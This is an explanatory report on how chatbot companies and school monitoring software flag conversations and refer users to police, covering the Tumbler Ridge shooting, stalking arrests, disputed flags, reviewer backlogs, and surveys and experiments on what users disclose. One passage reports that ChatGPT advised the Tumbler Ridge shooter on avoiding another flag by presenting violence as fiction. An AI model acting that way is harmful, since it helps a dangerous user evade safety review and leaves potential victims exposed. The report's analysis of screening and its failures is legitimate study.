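That is far better than the 0.9% in the worked example about planned violence, probably mainly because Gaggle looks for a wider range of problems. Pupils who need an adult's attention for some reason are much more common than pupils planning an attack. The figure also covers only alerts that reached the district, and the software may have flagged more.

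Homework caused many of the false alerts, but without those 200 or so, about 1,000 alerts would have remained, and about 60% of them would have been non-issues. Ignoring homework would also be risky, since a pupil might describe real abuse or despair in an essay.

The Lawrence figures don't measure recall, because officials checked only the alerts they received. They also don't apply directly to OpenAI's police referrals. A school can respond to a weak signal by having a counsellor talk to the pupil, whereas OpenAI says it calls the police only over an imminent and credible risk. Schools can also more easily find out whether an alert was justified, because staff can ask the pupil and watch what happens afterwards. OpenAI's reviewers usually have only the user's conversations and account history, so a similar figure from OpenAI would mostly reflect what reviewers concluded from reading them.

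Records from Vancouver, Washington, show that nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the district's enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an Associated Press article republished by Value the Markets. At the district's school for arts and academics, the figure was about one in four, and the principal called in one pupil over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The higher rate at that school fits the concern that false alarms repeatedly affect people who write fiction, although the article doesn't give the share of each school's alerts that were mistaken.

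School officials in Vancouver defend even the false alarms. One counsellor said an alert gives her a chance to meet a pupil she might not otherwise have met. But at Lawrence High School, security guards took a pupil out of class for questioning after she uploaded a photography portfolio, according to a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. She later worked out that the flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops, which had disappeared from her school account. Some alerts lead to involuntary mental health examinations. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging.

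## Individual cases of missed, correct and disputed flags

Company totals don't show how each decision was made, but court filings, letters and press reports about individual users sometimes record what the software flagged, what staff thought of it and what the user did next. The fullest record concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the killer's account eight months before the shooting but had not told the police.

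### Tumbler Ridge: what happened

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's software flagged her account. According to a later lawsuit, the reason was "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Mother Jones reported that she had discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources.

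The account then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees debated the second question. The Republic reported that OpenAI's standard for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company banned the account but concluded that it had not seen credible and imminent planning, and did not contact the police.

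Accounts differ on who made that decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert* (2026) attributes it to the employees who held the debate, while The Decoder attributes it to management. People suing OpenAI over the shooting allege that its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators.

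Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had been involved, and denied that public relations had played any part. The statement Bond quotes doesn't address whether the investigators had recommended a referral. If they had, the company's written standard may have been adequate, and the problem was that someone overrode the people trained to apply it. If they hadn't, the standard was probably too strict, and only then would looser criteria fix the problem.

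Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name, even though it has a system for detecting banned users who return. ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag, partly by presenting violence as fiction, according to the Mother Jones investigation, also published in Canada as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). In the hypothetical case of the man and his business partner, the reviewer cleared the man because he had been plotting a thriller, but a user who knows that reviewers excuse fiction can invent a novel as cover.

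On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils, a teacher and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after learning of the attack.

### What the software did and what people decided

In June 2025 the software correctly picked out one account from a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the reviewers agreed that its owner had broken the rules. The failure came afterwards, when people compared what she had written with the standard for calling the police, so flagging more conversations at the earlier stage would not have changed the outcome.

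The software failed at least once with the second account, because it did not recognise a banned user. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on February 26. O'Leary (2026) did not say whether the classifiers had flagged anything Van Rootselaar wrote on that account. If they had, a reviewer might have read the new conversations without knowing about the earlier ban, the most important piece of context.

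O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and regular checks on the software's thresholds for violence. She also said that OpenAI had worked with outside experts "several months ago" on the more flexible referral criteria it later described in its April post. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

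That claim is hard to test. By then OpenAI knew what Van Rootselaar had done, and a conversation about guns looks much more alarming to a reader who knows that its author later killed eight people. O'Leary also didn't say how many other old cases would meet the new criteria, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would be reporting a few more people to the police or thousands, including many who had never hurt anyone.

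If OpenAI loosened its criteria several months before late February, the new rules may already have been in force while the shooter was still alive, and someone who reread the June conversations under those rules might have referred her in time. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He said that Sam Altman had told him the reassessments were already under way. The results would give outsiders a first idea of how many more referrals the looser standard produces.

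Altman apologised to the town in April, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the account (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government have sued the company.

An earlier referral might not have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to act, but they would have needed legal grounds to search her home or detain her, and OpenAI's staff had found no imminent plan in her conversations. The referral would at least have let the police combine the chats with whatever else they could find out about her, which OpenAI could not do.

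It is harder to tell whether and where screening failed before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had more than 270 conversations with ChatGPT in the preceding year, according to *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026). Neither Lopez nor Bond, who also describes the case, reports whether OpenAI's software flagged any of them. The software may have missed signs of danger, a reviewer may have dismissed them, or the conversations may have contained few.

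### Referrals that led to arrests

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Palm Beach County, Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend in March 2026, a few weeks after they broke up. Lopez, citing the Palm Beach Post's account of court documents, quotes him as writing "I'm going to kill her by the end of this month". He described waiting for her with flowers in a gym car park and shooting her if she rejected him. In May, OpenAI sent an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed it to the county sheriff.

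The sheriff's detectives had evidence that OpenAI's reviewers lacked, because the woman had kept the anonymous threats she had been receiving from a series of phone numbers. Detectives compared these threats with two months of chat logs and found details that only Zhou was likely to know. The police learned of the crime through screening because the woman had not reported Zhou. She still had feelings for him and hoped he would stop.

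Zhou pleaded guilty on August 13 to making written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device, according to court records cited in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). He had faced up to 25 years in prison. The judge gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor, and withheld adjudication, so he has no formal felony conviction. The victim approved the plea agreement. Zhou's lawyer attributed his conduct to "a very difficult mental health episode" and noted that he had no criminal record.

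The flag was correct, but it may have come late. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates the conversation where he stated his intention to March, and the sheriff heard about it in May. His deadline for killing her, "by the end of this month," would have passed by then. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's software took weeks to flag him, the case waited for a reviewer, or the first messages didn't meet the standard for a referral.

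OpenAI also reported a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. Lopez says the alleged motive was to avoid child support. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a court released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Rijo takes these details from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, so they are third-hand. The September report he relies on mentions no verdict.

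The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A court would need those replies to judge the conversation properly, and they could help or hurt the farmer. A line such as "then I would wait behind the barn" reads differently if the chatbot had just asked what the villain of a story does next. But the replies could also show that ChatGPT had urged him to get help and he had carried on planning.

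These appear to be the two cases that OpenAI linked to in October as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots, although Rijo describes the second link only as a report on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, which fits Zhou's case. The two cases differ greatly as evidence. Zhou admitted to crimes, and messages his victim had saved corroborated the chat logs. The farmer disputes the accusation, and the reports about him mention no evidence apart from what he wrote to ChatGPT.

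Conversations with chatbots other than ChatGPT have also led to arrests. A Florida woman faced criminal charges after Anthropic's systems flagged what she had told Claude. Charges show that prosecutors took the flag seriously, but they are weaker evidence than a guilty plea that the flag was correct.

### Flags that users disputed

In 2025, a 13-year-old boy in DeLand, Florida, used a school device to ask ChatGPT "how to kill my friend in the middle of class". Gaggle, the school monitoring software whose alerts officials checked in Lawrence, Kansas, notified a sheriff's deputy at the school. The boy told deputies that he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. They arrested him anyway, and the Volusia County Sheriff's Office publicised the arrest to warn parents about such jokes.

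Nobody disputes what the boy typed, but people disagree about what he meant, and the sentence alone isn't enough to tell. His arrest is therefore poor evidence that he was dangerous. It also provides no evidence about OpenAI's screening, because the alert came from the school's software.

One of the best-documented cases of a harmless user predates ChatGPT. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021, his toddler had a painful swelling in the groin. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment, and Mark took them on his phone, which backed them up to Google. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics.

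Google closed Mark's account two days after he took the pictures. He lost his email, his stored photographs and his phone number, which Google also provided. He appealed and explained about the doctor, but Google refused to restore the account. The San Francisco police obtained his data from Google with a warrant, and their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused. Hill found a father in Houston who had lost his account in much the same way.

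Human review did not protect these men, because a reviewer who sees only the photograph has no more context than the software does. The nurse's message would have explained the photograph, just as the thriller explained the man's threat in the hypothetical case. The police cleared Mark, but that did not clear him with Google, which had its own rules and appeals process and did not have to accept the investigator's conclusion.

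A chatbot company could make the same mistake with a parent who uploads a picture of a rash and asks what it is. The comparison with threats is weaker. Whether a photograph is abuse material is already fixed when someone takes it, so police can often find out by learning how it came to be taken. With a threat, they have to judge what a person intends, which the person may not know.

### The people who read the flagged chats

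The decisions in these cases depend on what OpenAI calls a small team of reviewers. The Pulitzer Center republished an investigation of the team's backlog, featuring a woman named Sarah who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

Kwon defended the investigators in his statement to NPR, saying that on any working day they may face a decision that stays with them for life. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining AI companies' safety systems are the people who make money from them. Both men could be right, since a conscientious investigator may still have too many cases and no outsider to check the result.

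A shortage of reviewers can make a correct flag useless. In an invented example, twenty reviewers who spend ten minutes on each case can read 960 cases in an eight-hour day. If the software flags 1,500 conversations a day, the backlog grows by 540 a day and reaches 16,200 after a month. Reviewers who read the cases in order would then get to a new one about 17 days after the software flagged it. By then, a user who had written that he would act at the weekend would have done so or changed his mind.

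The team could read the most alarming cases first, but then it would never reach 36% of the flags. The man's message about his business partner scored 0.83, just above the cut-off of 0.80, so it would probably be among those nobody read. The software would have flagged his message, but leaving the lowest-scoring flags unread would have the same effect as raising the threshold without announcing it.

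Hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait, but more strangers would read private conversations. More reviewers alone would not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge, because reviewers reached that case in June 2025 and a dozen people had time to argue about it.

### Which cases become public

Journalists and courts hear about some kinds of screening decision far more often than others.

| What happened | How outsiders could find out |
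|---|---|
| Reviewers rightly close a harmless case | Almost never, since the user may not know that anyone read the chat |
| Reviewers wrongly close a dangerous case | Someone gets hurt, and the company or the police later find the chats |
| Police charge a user after a referral | Court records and police statements |
| Police visit a harmless user | The user has to tell a journalist or go to court |
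| A referral prevents an attack | No one can observe an attack that didn't happen |

The first row probably contains most of the decisions that reviewers make about possible violence, but no published case comes from it. A harmless person visited by the police also has good reason to keep quiet, because telling the story would reveal what he typed. Mark spoke to the New York Times on condition that it withheld his surname. The shortage of published cases in which chatbot companies wrongly reported someone is therefore weak evidence that such mistakes are rare.

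A single case can prove that a failure is possible and show where it occurred. Tumbler Ridge proves that a company can detect a future killer, ban her and lose track of her. It can't show how often this happens or what the downsides of preventing it would be. Suppose that 1,000 people a year write to ChatGPT much as Van Rootselaar did and that one of them goes on to kill. Reporting all of them would send the police to 999 people who would never have attacked anyone. If only five people a year wrote that way and one of them killed, the same rule would cause four mistaken visits. Many people who would accept the rule in the second situation would reject it in the first, yet the documents from Tumbler Ridge would be identical in both.

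Successful referrals are just as hard to count. Zhou's guilty plea establishes that he threatened and stalked a woman, but not that he would have killed her. He may have been venting, or the arrest and the ankle monitor may have saved her life. The same is true of every arrest made before anyone is attacked, so a list of arrests in which nobody died can't show whether a company stopped would-be killers or reported only people who would never have acted.

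## What users say they hold back: surveys and interviews

Any chilling effect depends on what users believe, and recent polls suggest that many doubt their chats are private but don't know who can see them or what a company might do with them.

### What people believe about who reads their chats

For its *Survey*, the search company DuckDuckGo asked 1,944 American adults in June 2026, including some who don't use AI, whether they knew six facts about how chatbot companies handle conversations. One was that employees can review them. Of all respondents, 43% knew none of the six facts, so at most 57% knew about employee review. Among self-described active users, about a third knew none. Only 25% of all respondents knew that courts or the police can subpoena chats. None of the six facts concerned referrals to the police.

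These percentages are a rough guide. DuckDuckGo set quotas for age, gender and region but didn't weight the results. It also sells a rival chat service that it promotes as private, and the marketing news site PPC Land points out that the questions came from a company with an interest in the answers.

People who don't know the details may assume that chats aren't confidential. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, who on average doubted that their conversations would stay private. The average answer was probably about 0.4 standard deviations towards doubt, based on the test statistic (6.9/√300). If the baseline was the neutral point and the answers followed a bell curve, about two thirds of users were doubtful.

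*73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a poll by the trend-tracking company Exploding Topics, found that 39.9% of AI users suspected companies might "save or review" their chats. That wording combines two different beliefs. Anyone who has scrolled through old chats knows that the company saves them, but may not suspect that employees read them.

Users also disagree about the law. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) interviewed 21 people about using general-purpose chatbots for mental health. One thought that talking to a chatbot should have the same privacy protection as talking to a counsellor, while another doubted that any law really protected the chats.

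The Tumbler Ridge shooting made reporting by AI companies a public issue in Canada. The Angus Reid Institute (2026) found in March that 32% of Canadians would require AI companies to report "potentially illegal" activity to the authorities, and another 45% would require it only if the activity is illegal. In April, 77% of respondents to a subscriber survey by the business news site The Logic (2026) supported mandatory reports of suspected imminent violence. Nearly all of them also had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy. Subscribers to a business site aren't typical Canadians, however. Both polls asked what companies should do about dangerous users, so respondents may not have considered that a reviewer could misread their own chats.

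### Why worried people keep confiding

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up substantially since the summer of 2024, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). But more adults expect AI to affect them negatively than positively.

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the *privacy paradox*. In the survey of 300 ChatGPT users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, but nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT and over a third their personal finances. So more than a quarter of the users must have discussed their health even though they considered such conversations sensitive. DuckDuckGo found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist.

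Part of the gap may exist because people readily say they are worried. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), a representative survey of 1,454 people, 79% were concerned about privacy violations. But more than 70% were concerned about every major risk on the list, so some respondents may have been agreeing that chatbots are worrying in general.

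Other users are worried but don't know how to protect themselves. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which people rarely used chatbots' privacy controls, and many misunderstood what happens when they delete data or opt out of training. A user might opt out of training and then write freely, believing that safety reviewers can no longer read the chat.

The paradox is consistent with some users holding back. A man who asks about antidepressants but leaves out the most important detail, his suicide attempt, still counts as having "discussed health" in a survey. He may also have reasonably decided that the advice was worth some loss of privacy.

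BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* reports on a poll from ChatOn, which makes a chatbot app. More than half of respondents avoided sharing sensitive personal details, 42% wouldn't upload confidential files, and 36% avoided discussing work. People have many reasons to keep such things private, including concerns about hackers and employers, so these figures don't show how many held back because of screening.

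### What users do during a conversation

Interviews and observation give a better idea than surveys of why people withhold information, but the samples are small. Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024), in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, interviewed 13 people who used two chatbots, analysed their chat logs, and identified nine privacy harms and nine risks. They started from a legal theory in which surveillance can be harmful simply because it makes someone uncomfortable, so a user who feels uneasy about a chatbot recording her private details has been harmed even if no employee ever reads them. The sample is too small to show how common this discomfort is.

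Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT to write emails and summarise documents that contained names, addresses and social security numbers. The students thought aloud as they worked. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about privacy.

In the first one-hour session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, whenever they tried to send certain personal details, a panel offered to remove the details, make them vaguer or replace them with fake ones. The students then took more steps to protect their privacy, including some the panel hadn't suggested.

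This fits the idea that people forget about privacy while they are busy and act on it when reminded. But every student did the session without the panel first, so some of the change could have come from practice or from guessing the study's purpose. The students also handled invented details, which people may protect less carefully than their own.

A chatbot that seems understanding can make people less guarded. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American users and kept any mention of privacy out of the recruitment material. The paper reports its results in bands, which correspond to these numbers of people:

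| What participants reported | Term in the paper | People out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared more when the chatbot seemed empathetic | Almost all | 16 to 20 |
| Took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations | Most | 12 to 15 |
| Used only text, because they feared saying too much by voice | A few | 1 to 5 |

Almost all the participants thought the chatbot's empathy was a programmed imitation, but they still found its replies comforting. One woman talked to a chatbot at length about her father's death. A man said he could tell ChatGPT embarrassing things because it was a computer program. A few people assumed that developers of an empathetic chatbot would protect their data better, which could lead them to confide more in a service that offers no extra protection.

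One participant in Cao and colleagues' study became less open when a chatbot responded to its own mistake with sympathy, which felt manipulative. Another said he was less likely to share deeply personal details with ChatGPT because someone might read them. The study recruited only people who had experienced a chatbot as empathetic, so it probably left out many of the users who confide least.

Some users change what they write or where they write it. Zhang and colleagues, as summarised by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, found that ChatGPT users sometimes removed personal details by hand or avoided a task. A woman can still get advice about her husband's violence if she leaves out his name, but not if she avoids the subject.

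One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, used Claude almost exclusively for these conversations, trusting Anthropic's privacy protections more than OpenAI's. Anthropic also screens conversations, so they could still be flagged there. Across the study, participants who knew more about companies' data practices weren't reliably more worried or more careful.

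Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed had probably never heard that a chatbot company might report them to the police. They were recruited between June and August 2025, and OpenAI didn't describe its police referrals until August 26.

### School pupils who know about monitoring

*Hand in hand*, a report by the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, surveyed a representative sample of 1,030 pupils in grades 9 to 12 between June and August 2025. Of the pupils, 87% said their school monitors what they do online, compared with 50% of parents.

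More pupils are monitored than are comfortable with it, and some report that monitoring led to punishment or contact with the police. According to the report, these consequences remain common but have levelled off or declined slightly. Its chapter on monitoring doesn't cover whether pupils hold back, so the evidence on that comes from earlier research.

The best-known figure predates ChatGPT. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) describes a survey in which 60% of pupils said they don't share their true thoughts or ideas online "because they know they are being monitored". This wording combines a behaviour with its cause, so a girl who keeps quiet online because her classmates would mock her might still agree, since the first half is true and the second sounds plausible.

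The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) similarly reports that monitored pupils avoided expressing their thoughts and feelings online, and that some didn't look at resources that could have helped them. The second effect is more worrying because a pupil who avoids searching for help with self-harm may not find it elsewhere.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) interviewed twenty parents whose children had suffered consequences from monitoring. Even parents who supported the software said it had a "chilling effect" on how openly children expressed themselves. The parents could describe the harm in detail, but the researchers chose them because monitoring had already affected their children, so their accounts don't show how most pupils react.

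Chatbot users at home may hold back less than pupils do. Pupils know that alerts may go to a teacher who can punish them and whom they will see the next day, whereas ChatGPT's reviewers are strangers. Pupils can sometimes move a private conversation to their own phone, although 29% of teachers at monitored schools said the monitoring covers pupils' personal devices too. A pupil who stays silent on a school laptop may therefore be confiding in a person or a chatbot elsewhere.

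### People with suicidal thoughts

Some people hide suicidal thoughts from others because they fear the police. The website Speaking of Suicide (2025) explains that many people expect that anyone they tell will call 911 and that the police will take them to a psychiatric hospital against their will. In *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a volunteer guessed that about 75% of high-risk texters end the conversation when asked for details such as their surname or location, though he warned that his guess wasn't data. Another crisis-line worker thought that people who feared a police call might feel safer with a chatbot if they believed it wouldn't call the police.

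A woman whose partner had died by suicide wrote that ChatGPT had saved her life, partly because she could say she was suicidal without someone calling the police. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) quotes her account among other favourable ones. It shows that this concern mattered to at least one user, but not how common the concern is, because favourable accounts leave out people who felt betrayed by a chatbot or never dared to confide in one.

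The motive was less prominent in a survey of people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 American adults, mostly recruited through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America. The main reasons for turning to AI were:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
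| Fear that other people would judge them | 33% |
| No access to a professional or peer at the time | 32% |
| Not wanting to burden anyone | 26% |

Only four of the 53 described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, so the survey provides little evidence about people in the most danger. It also ran in May and June 2025, before OpenAI's announcement about police referrals.

Even so, the answers suggest that people who chose a chatbot to escape human judgement have a particular reason to mind if a person reads the conversation. If they stopped confiding in chatbots, they could also end up with less support, since they might not call a helpline instead. After talking to the chatbot, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew, but none reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one.

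Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals. The study measured intentions, and people may act differently in a crisis.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, but some people may fear that it does. A user who has only read that ChatGPT "reports people" could keep quiet about wanting to die.

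### Why surveys can be wrong in both directions

Surveys overstate withholding when the question suggests the answer, as in the 2021 pupil survey. People may also say they are careful because it sounds sensible, or describe what they think they would do rather than what they have done. Researchers can reduce these problems by first asking whether someone recently decided not to type something, then asking why, with monitoring as one of several possible reasons.

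When the most frightened people don't take part, surveys understate how much users hold back. Someone who won't tell a chatbot about violent thoughts is unlikely to tell a researcher either. A survey of current users also misses anyone who has stopped using chatbots.

Both errors can occur in the same survey. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users hold back because they fear a report, and that only 20 of them answer the survey, compared with 450 of the other 900. If those 20 say they hold back, and a leading question causes 10% of the 450 to say so too, the total is 65 of 470 respondents, or 14%. This is close to the true 10%, but 45 of the 65 don't hold back. Better wording could correct those 45 answers, but it wouldn't add the 80 frightened users who never replied.

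## Experiments that change what people believe about who is reading

An experiment that randomly assigns who expects to be monitored can separate people who fall silent because of monitoring from people who would have kept quiet anyway, which a survey can't do. In the simplest design, researchers tell one group that staff may read their conversations, promise a second group confidentiality, and tell a third group nothing. They then compare what the groups write, or what they say they would write. Cautious people are about equally likely to end up in each group, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from what the groups were told.

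No published experiment appears to have varied what people believe about the screening of their chatbot conversations. In trials from 2025 and 2026, researchers varied what people believed about a chatbot's memory, identity or motives, but none seem to have told some users that an employee might read their chats or that the company might call the police. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied one part of that message.

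### A chatbot that promises to forget

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) randomly assigned 127 Americans to one of two chatbots. Each person talked with their chatbot twice, roughly a day apart, once about loneliness and lost relationships and once about hobbies. One chatbot called itself a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation. The other called itself a companion that would remember, and it displayed the first chat during the second session.

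The promise to forget made people more comfortable only when the conversation about loneliness came first. Average comfort was then 5.92 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.20 with the companion, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals typically vary). The estimate is imprecise because only about half the participants talked about loneliness first. When hobbies came first, comfort did not differ between the two, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion.

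More comfort did not clearly lead to more disclosure. People who talked to the stranger wrote about 84 words per session, compared with 71 for the companion, but chance could explain the difference. Both groups rated their own honesty at around 6.5 out of 7, so neither chatbot could have scored much higher. The researchers chose not to read what people wrote, so they couldn't tell whether one group had revealed more serious things.

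The two chatbots differed in more than memory. The stranger said that forgetting would help it avoid judging people, while the companion promised closeness, which some participants found intrusive. A simple notice that a company deletes chats after 30 days might have no such effect. The typical conversation also lasted only three or four minutes, which gave participants little time to become comfortable confessing something.

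Studies of other kinds of notice in chatbot conversations have had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew beforehand that it was trying to persuade them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a trial with 2,800 participants, a banner warned some people that the chatbot tended to agree with its users. The warning changed their opinion of the chatbot but not how much the chatbot influenced them. A notice about human review could likewise make people uneasy without changing what they type, so a trial would have to measure both.

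### Believing that a person is listening

In the best-known experiment on a hidden human listener, reported in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had people talk aloud to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about things like their sleep and what they were proud of. The researchers told some participants that software controlled the interviewer, and the others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. They told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity.

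People who believed they were talking only to a computer were less afraid of being judged than people who expected a human listener, scoring 16.5 against 18.6 on a questionnaire. They also tried less hard to make a good impression. A human operator actually controlled some of the interviews in each group, but this made no difference to either result. One participant who expected a human listener said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

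The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. With a gap of 0.4, the average person who expected a human listener would be more fearful than about two thirds of those who didn't. The difference in impression management was 0.37 standard deviations.

These results are weaker evidence about what people reveal. The questionnaires measured how people felt about the interview, not whether their answers were true, although USC Today, the university's news service, reported that people were more honest about their symptoms. The researchers also kept only 154 of the 239 people they recruited, partly because they excluded anyone who didn't believe what they had been told about the interviewer. A chatbot company's notice would reach sceptics as well, so its average effect could be smaller.

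A follow-up study, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), compared what American service members told a virtual interviewer after a year in Afghanistan with what they wrote on the official health form, which goes on their military record. They reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either the official form or an anonymous version of it, so fear for their careers can't fully explain the difference. The interviewer's friendly manner may have helped. In a second, larger sample, the difference was similar but not statistically significant.

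### Later studies that found the opposite

More recent experiments have often found that people open up less to a machine. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script, one introduced as a chatbot called D12 and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants disclosed more to Sam, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. With only 22 people, a few unusually talkative participants could strongly affect the result.

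A much larger trial found a smaller difference. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 334 German students exchanged written answers to personal questions with a partner labelled as either human or AI. The partner's answers came from the same prepared sets under both labels. Students wrote an average of 182 words to partners labelled AI and 198 to those labelled human, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

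Participants in both groups used 34% of their words to talk about themselves, their emotions and their relationships, which the researchers describe as no difference in self-disclosure. But one group wrote shorter answers, which therefore contained fewer such words, about 62 compared with 68. Counting words also can't show how serious a disclosure is. "I love my happy family" would score higher than "I have the pills and picked a night", even though the second reveals far more.

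People who imagine a medical consultation also tend to prefer a human. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine discussing their mental health with a doctor in person, a doctor by computer, or a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in person, 4.23 for the doctor by computer and 3.85 for the chatbot. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Many participants also seem to have misunderstood the second scenario. People assigned to the doctor by computer gave an average answer of 5.12 when asked whether they had chatted with a machine, on a scale where 7 meant they strongly agreed. The study is therefore a poor test of how people respond to a human they can't see.

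These findings don't necessarily contradict the 2014 experiment, because the human had a different role. In the later studies, the human answered the participants and might offer sympathy or medical help. In 2014, everyone talked to the same animated character, and the human only listened in. A reviewer at OpenAI is much closer to that listener, since she reads the conversation without taking part. The 2014 experiment is therefore the better guide to human review, even though its technology is out of date.

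The experiment still exaggerates how present a reviewer is, because participants expected someone to watch them live throughout the interview, whereas most chatbot users will never have their conversations reviewed. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which people write their answers on paper and seal them in an envelope so that the interviewer can't see them. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will read the answers later. A stranger who reads their answers later may therefore inhibit people less than someone listening live.

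### Promises of confidentiality and reminders of surveillance

Doctors often promise confidentiality with exceptions for danger, which is a closer parallel to a chatbot company's rules. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, Ford and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian high school pupils and asked them to imagine being the patient. Depending on the recording, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

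| What the doctor said | Willing to discuss sensitive matters | Willing to return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 39% | 53% |
| Either kind of promise | 46.5% | 67% |

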